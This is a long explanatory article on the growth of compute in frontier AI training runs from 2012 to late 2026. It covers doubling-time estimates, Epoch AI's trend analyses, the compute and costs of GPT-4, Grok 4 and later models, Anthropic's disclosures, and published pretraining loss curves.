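# What frontier training runs since 2022 showed about the growth of AI training compute

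## When did the 3.4-month doubling end, and what rate replaced it?

Developers train a modern AI model on a large body of data. The training program repeatedly makes predictions, compares them with the right answers, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The whole process, from untrained model to finished one, is a training run. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP in its final run, excluding experiments and failed attempts.

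The compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold a year between 2012 and about 2018, and has grown four- to fivefold a year since then. This growth matters because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to increases in scale.

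Researchers quote compute growth either as a doubling time or as a growth factor, which is how many times larger compute becomes in a year. A doubling time of *d* months gives a growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. Doubling every 3.4 months means about 11.5x a year, doubling every 5.2 months means about 5x, and doubling every six months means 4x. Moore's law, the observation that transistor density doubles about every two years, gives about 1.4x. Over five years, 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, 5x by about 3,000, and a 3.4-month doubling by about 200,000.

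### OpenAI's trend line and its last two points

The 3.4-month figure comes from *AI and compute*, an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez dated 16 May 2018. They collected 15 fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate how much. They counted single training runs rather than the capacity of the biggest data center because they considered the single run "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The distinction is still useful because a company's total compute also covers experiments and answering users. The run behind the best model also need not be the largest, since a better method can make up for less compute.

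Amodei and Hernandez used two methods to estimate the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network from which they measured the growth up to AlphaGo Zero. They first counted operations. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, going through the set 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training triples the total because the program must also work backward through the network to find out what to adjust. The product is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They then checked this against the hardware. Two graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) running for five or six days at an assumed third of their top speed would also perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

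The line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5, the figure quoted a day later in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in late 2017, were at its upper end. The post puts the total increase since 2012 at more than 300,000x. That is about 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take just over five years, almost exactly the time from AlexNet to those two systems. OpenAI thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but did not promise that it would last.

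In April 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled after the post came out. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes his argument. Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued over those 31 months, the increase would have been about 550-fold.

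So the old trend had clearly broken, but it is less clear that growth had nearly stopped. OpenAI's trend line and Lyzhov's comparison both depend on AlphaGo Zero, which used an extraordinary amount of compute for its year. OpenAI's line ends there, which makes it too steep, and Lyzhov's comparison starts there, which makes later growth look too slow.

Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems. The 31 from OpenAI's period, AlexNet to AlphaZero, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the much slower rate they found for 2012 to 2022 as a whole, a doubling every 5.7 months.

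"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" gives two possible readings of the data. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate class of very large corporate projects split off in late 2015, with training compute that started far above the ordinary trend and doubled only about every ten months. The paper favors the second reading, partly because it better predicted what happened after 2017, but says this preference is not confident. It first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

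### Epoch's 2024 estimate

The dataset behind that paper grew into Epoch AI's database, and in 2024 Epoch repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models, up from 98 in 2022. A model counts as notable if it appears in a paper with over 1,000 citations, sets a record on a recognized benchmark, has historical importance, or runs in a widely used product. Epoch also replaced the old threshold for very large models with a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten highest to date when it was released.

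For each group, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date and calculated the growth factor from the slope. It estimated the intervals by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
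| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Epoch summarizes recent growth as 4x to 5x a year. The narrow intervals on some rows cover only sampling error, and the choice of definition can matter more. The frontier figure of 5.3x barely changes when the cut-off moves from the ten largest models to any number between five and twenty, but applying the 2022 threshold to the same data gives 3.7x.

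Epoch's and OpenAI's numbers also differ partly because of how each chose its models. Epoch finds that compute for frontier models grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020. That period includes about two years after the likely slowdown, so the earlier rate must have been somewhat higher, but still well short of OpenAI's 11.5x. Compute for OpenAI's 15 hand-picked systems seems to have grown faster than compute for the ten largest models as a group.

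The 9.5x a year in the language-model rows is a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the old trend. Epoch attributes this growth to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems in other fields, which they reached around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 (90% interval: April 2019 to December 2021). After that, the largest language models could grow only as fast as the frontier, at about 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 5x a year since 2020.

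Growth was similar at individual companies. Training compute for the largest models grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, all with wide intervals. OpenAI's flagship GPT series alone gives 10.9x, close to the 2018 figure, but that estimate rests on only five models and has an interval of 4x to 63x. Epoch notes that a slowing trend fits those models better.

### How firm is the break around 2018?

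*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) also found a bend in the frontier trend. It used only the models in Epoch's data that were trained with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and found that a line with a kink fitted them far better than a straight one. Because the data are Epoch's, this supports Epoch's reading of them but does not test the underlying estimates.

The size and date of the slowdown are much less certain than its existence. Estimates of both depend heavily on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program. Epoch left them out of its main estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual in machine learning. The estimates also depend on whether the fitted line may only bend or may also jump to a new level. Epoch's appendix gives results for all four combinations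 of these choices.

| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape of the break | Growth after the break | Best date | Interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Bend only | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 |
| Excluded | Jump allowed | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 | September 2014 to June 2020 |
| Included | Bend only | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 | December 2016 to January 2018 |
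| Included | Jump allowed | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 | December 2016 to April 2019 |

Including the two AlphaGo systems lowers the recent rate from 4.2x to 3.3x if the trend line can change slope but not jump. Both systems used so much compute for their time that they pull up the line just before the break, which makes the later part less steep. Epoch's main text presents 3.3x as the best fit with these systems included. In its appendix, however, a version that allows a jump does better on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. That version gives a recent rate of 4.4x, so 3.3x is best taken as a low-end case.

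In all four cases, some kind of break fit the data better than an unbroken line in every one of Epoch's resamples. The faster growth most likely ended in early 2018, shortly before OpenAI published its post, but the range runs from October 2016 to August 2019 (described as an 80% interval in Epoch's text but 90% in its appendix). The slowdown appears only at the frontier. For notable models as a whole, Epoch found no kind of break that fit clearly better than steady growth from 2010 onward, and it could not rule out a slight acceleration.

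### A tentative explanation

Epoch suggests that there was a "compute overhang" from 2010 to 2018, when experiments were small compared with what existing hardware could support. Once developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more of the available chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, further growth required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

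OpenAI's own figures fit this story well. AlexNet used two GPUs. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight, those from 2014 to 2016 used ten to a hundred, and a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs used 800 for four weeks. Going from two chips to 800 multiplies compute by 400 even if the chips get no faster, but a field can make that jump only once with equipment it already has. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, adding chips remained the main source of growth after 2018, followed by longer runs and faster hardware. By then, though, companies had to build the clusters.

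Epoch says it is not confident in this account. Sevilla and colleagues had listed other possible reasons for slow growth among the largest models: the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many machines, limited budgets, and large models that companies did not disclose. The shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018, though it may have slowed growth in the following years. If companies left large models undisclosed, part of the apparent slowdown would come from missing data. On budgets, Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the old growth rate "cannot be sustained for long".

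### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits the newer rate of 4x to 5x a year much better than a 3.4-month doubling. OpenAI released GPT-3 in late May 2020, after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4 about 2.8 years later, in March 2023. Over that time, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 49, which would put GPT-4 at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 5x a year multiplies it by 91, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 3.4-month doubling multiplies it by more than 900, which gives about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the first two predictions. The third is about 14 times that estimate.

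Epoch made a similar check with Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5x a year would give 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵. The old doubling time would have given about 1.6 × 10²⁷, some 30 times the estimate.

Neither company has published its figure, so these checks rely on Epoch's estimates. Epoch based its GPT-4 estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, which Epoch trusts only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction. That margin is just wide enough for GPT-4 alone to fit the old trend. Gemini Ultra makes that hard to believe, because the old trend could have continued only if Epoch had enormously underestimated both models' compute. Epoch based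 its Gemini Ultra estimate partly on hardware details and partly on the model's benchmark scores. When tested on models of known size, the benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The exercise is also partly circular, because Epoch derived its rate of 4x to 5x a year from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch therefore asked what a forecaster could have predicted using only models from before GPT-3. In that earlier data, compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the frontier. Projecting those two rates to March 2023 puts the largest run between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This wide range contains the estimate for GPT-4, and its upper end is only a quarter of what the 3.4-month doubling would have required.

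## Have the leading models since 2025 kept to that rate?

The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 4x a year until July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. No larger run has become public since. Most of the best-performing models have used far less compute than the trend implies, because developers found cheaper ways to improve models than making training runs bigger.

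### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, above 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year over that time would have given 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, while 5x a year would have given about 9 × 10²⁶.

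The same trend of 4x a year reaches about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early December 2026, seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. No company has announced a run near that size, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. The record for training compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If Grok 4 still holds it, growth from GPT-3 to December 2026 averages only 3.1x a year. That is a lower bound, since a company may have trained a larger model without announcing it. Epoch's 5x is an average over more than six years, so a pause at the end would barely change it.

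A shortage of chips explains part of the pause. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch data analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000, and the company also needed its GPUs for experiments and for running finished models for users. Tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Repeating that every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. He expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

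### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

The biggest runs have not reliably produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A threefold increase over that period is growth of about 1.6x a year, not far above Moore's law. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Transformer similarly reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

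GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest departure from the trend among leading models. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more. The explanation involves how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then prepares it for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

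That balance stopped making sense around September 2024, because researchers had developed new techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and added far less to the total. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301.

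Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on improved post-training to match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

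This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself or post-train a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. Developers must also design those tasks and test many variations before committing to a long run. Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a small one to imitate it.

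Benchmark results fit the idea that post-training drove progress in this period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

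Epoch expected the savings to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, and further growth would then take as much compute as growth in pretraining. OpenAI was also expecting large new data centers. In September 2025 Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though a lack of good training data or practice tasks could prevent this.

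OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but without the figures needed to check the forecast. Even with those figures, the comparison might be hard to make. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

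On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same on social media, and added that many of the models had used considerably less. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026).

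A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses less than five times as much compute as GPT-4's did. Even if a Claude model released at the start of 2026 was just under that limit, growth since GPT-4 would be less than 1.8x a year.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 4x-a-year line from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | below about 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
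| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | during 2026 | below 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same performance for less compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a stronger suggestion from the same article, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to define which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

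Better methods can only partly replace larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design that activates only part of the network at a time reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer therefore cannot keep shrinking its runs and expect the same savings. This doesn't contradict Kaplan's suggestion, since 10²⁶ FLOP is already a very large run, but a company with equally good methods and more compute should still get a better model.

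The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and those may be the models that matter here. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but Anthropic has not said whether the model was under the limit. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed outside estimates of model size, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He suggested perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. That would be above GPT-4.5's known minimum but below Grok 4, and less than a fifth of what the 4x line gives for mid-2026.

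Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still less than half of the line's value for January 2027. Anthropic has postponed pretraining that model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

### How far outside estimates can be trusted

Nesov revised several earlier estimates after the disclosure, including one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models. Nesov had worked backward from Anthropic's prices, making assumptions about its profit margin and how efficiently it uses its chips, and now thinks the true figure may be about four times lower. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the older one assumed low-precision arithmetic, which chips perform at least twice as fast.

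Epoch acknowledges that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Where data are missing, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, but it could test this approach only on models whose developers had disclosed enough to check. If a secretive company has better methods than anyone else, its models will score like much larger ones, and Epoch's estimates will be too high.

An error of that kind would lower the long-run growth rate only modestly. If outsiders were right about the 2020 models but overestimated the 2026 models' compute by a factor of four, growth of 5x a year over those six years would fall to 4x. The effect is much larger over a shorter period. Transformer mentions claims that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, calls them dubious, and says that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, growth would be 5.3x a year using the higher figure and 2.0x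 using the lower one.

Anthropic's statement does not directly affect the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, which other companies trained, but it makes any estimate inferred from a model's performance less credible. Undisclosed large runs, by contrast, would make the estimated growth too low. Growth of 4x to 5x a year is well supported up to early 2025, plausible up to Grok 4, and unconfirmed after that.

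### What the loss data reveal about compute

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of its progress, the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model assigns to each correct next piece of text, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while 机器之心 lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

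Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Raschka (2026) took the data as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

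The same data support Epoch's account of GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Capability still rose, according to scores 机器之心 gives from Anthropic's in-house version of the Capabilities Index. GPT-4o reached 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although their losses were almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

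A run's compute cannot be inferred from its loss alone, because larger runs, better methods and better data all lower loss. A rough calculation suggests that compute alone cannot explain the fall in 2026. Loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115, about four times as much, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If each drop of 0.028 required only three times as much compute, four such drops would require 81 times as much, which would put GPT-6.2 Astra above 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the 4x line. The compute required would probably be even higher, because each further tripling usually lowers loss by less.

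Larger runs may still have contributed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous critique of METR's analysis, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026. In this account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and later used spare compute for a few progressively larger runs. If so, the sudden fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and Epoch's forecast for GPT-6 may have been right. gw considers this the best explanation so far but does not claim to have proved it.

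Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI's measurements did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so failing to correct for this could have hidden some progress in the flat years and exaggerated the later acceleration. OpenAI also says that its test set is small.

Anthropic's loss curve bends at about the same time. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September, better than the 0.250 of the larger Fable 5 in June. A smaller model overtaking a larger one within three months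 suggests better methods, though training a small model for long enough can use as much compute as training a large one.

METR had access to Anthropic's confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's AI R&D acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay suggests that the sentence may rule out only a faster rate of growth, and not a single large jump in compute with Mythos.

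Small final runs can also depend on a lot of compute used elsewhere. METR credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's acceleration in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45, so doubling experiment compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on compute is growing 4x a year.

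## Did rising costs halt the growth, as critics of the old trend expected?

Rising costs have not halted the growth of training compute, and they probably did not cause the slowdown around 2018 either. The critics were right that no budget could keep up for long with compute that doubled every 3.4 months, but that trend ended while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars at most. Growth has been slower since then, and companies have so far earned or borrowed enough to pay for it.

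### The case against the old trend

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford to continue OpenAI's trend. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

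Carey assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. Costs would take 3.7 to 4.6 years to rise 2,000-fold from $10 million to that ceiling, so the trend would end in 2022 or early 2023. The US government could afford $200 billion if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project, which would extend the trend to 2023 or 2024. Specialized chips that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper would add only three or four years.

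Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years each tenfold increase takes, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error moves the limits three to six months earlier.

OpenAI was more optimistic. Carey quotes its co-founder Greg Brockman telling a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years. In its 2018 post, OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit growth, but thought absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. At Carey's rates, a hardware cost of $5 million in 2018 would grow to $1 trillion within six to seven and a half years.

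In 2022 Lohn and Musser calculated what it would cost to follow the same trend line, in work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and estimated that one cost $450 on rented Google chips running at top speed. They first assumed that this price would stay constant and that developers could get as many chips as they could pay for.

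If the trend had continued, a model trained at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost more than $450 million. The cost of a training run would have matched the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility by October 2022, and the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By June 2026, a single run would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year. At 3.4 months per doubling, the cost would double almost 16 times in those 54 months, from $450 million to about $27 trillion.

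Cheaper compute would push the date back only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Even at the faster rate, demand would double seven times in the time it took the price to halve.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years and might already have done so, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. They expected growth to slow rather than stop. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times larger than GPT-3, would need 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost about $200 million. Epoch's estimate for the actual GPT-4 is equivalent to about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days.

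### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford, 2024) estimated what developers spent on 45 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. A company can reuse its chips after a run, so charging their full price to one model would overstate its cost. The paper therefore used an amortized cost, the share of the hardware's price that belongs to one run.

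The cost estimates start with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. They reduce that price by about 28% for each year between the hardware becoming available and the start of training, because newer chips offer more computation for the money. The cost of a run is then the value the hardware lost during training, at 32% of its starting value per year of use, plus the cost of electricity.

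Suppose a chip and its share of the other equipment cost $10,000, and a 90-day run begins a year after the chip becomes available. The equipment is worth about $7,200 when the run begins and loses about another $570 during it, less than 6% of the original price.

By this method, the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. In a later revision of the paper, the sample was cut to 41 models and the rate was the same, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

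As a check, Cottier and colleagues also multiplied the hours of chip use by the price of renting the chips from cloud companies. Costs estimated this way grew 2.6x a year, close to the first result, but individual estimates were about twice as high on average. The researchers consider the higher figures less realistic because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The growth rate of costs depends somewhat on whether Google's models are included. Google trains them on its own chips, called TPUs, which it does not sell, so the researchers had to estimate the chips' cost. Without Google's models, costs grew 2.9x a year.

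Costs have grown more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.2x a year since 2018. If costs grew 2.4x a year, then each year a dollar bought roughly 1.75 times as much compute as the year before. Better chips account for more than half of that improvement, since their performance per dollar rose about 1.4x a year at fixed numerical precision. Much of the rest probably came from faster, less precise arithmetic.

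Google's chips lowered costs further. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra cost $30 million to train and GPT-4 cost $40 million, although Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute. Google avoided the markup that other companies pay for GPUs, and its chips had already lost more than half their value when training began.

The $40 million for GPT-4 is much lower than other published figures because they count different things:

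| Cost of GPT-4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Depreciation and electricity for the final run |
| About $80 million | The final run at cloud rental prices, if GPT-4 fits the average twofold gap |
| $90 million | Hardware depreciation over the model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts |
| $800 million | Buying the hardware outright |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which fits the cost of the whole project better than the cost of the final run. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, including GPT-4, hardware made up 47% to 65% of total development cost, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. If the hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million, developing the model cost about $140 million to $190 million in total.

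All of these estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their figures for a single run on GPUs accurate only within a factor of three to four, so GPT-4's final run could have cost anything from about $12 million to $160 million. One of the few checks suggests that the estimates can be too low. Meta's records for its model OPT-175B imply a cost of $1.98 million, while the amortized method gives $0.7 million and the cloud method $1.5 million. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that affects all models equally does not change it.

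The same method puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero's final run at $600,000. Carey's $10 million figure also covered experiments, but even starting from $600,000 instead would have postponed the limits by only 1.4 to 1.7 years. The low cost of the final run also makes it unlikely that developers ran out of money in 2018, since Google could easily have paid for a run ten times larger.

Rising costs can still slow growth long before a company runs out of money, because larger purchases take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent GPUs almost immediately if it spends less than $30 million, but needs about half a year to buy $30 million to $1 billion worth. Building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years.

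### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they would reach about $310 million in July 2025 and $1.1 billion in January 2027.

Costs were ahead of that forecast when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million, a figure it reached in two ways. It multiplied 246 million hours of use of Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of about $2 an hour. Epoch had to infer the chip hours from xAI's often vague public statements. It also added the hardware's depreciation to the cost of electricity, the same basis as the $40 million for GPT-4. By these estimates, cost grew about 2.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which is faster than forecast but within the 95% interval. The gap between the forecast $310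 million and the estimated $490 million is small compared with the uncertainty in either model's cost.

Over the same period, compute grew about 24-fold and cost about 12-fold, so the price of a FLOP roughly halved.

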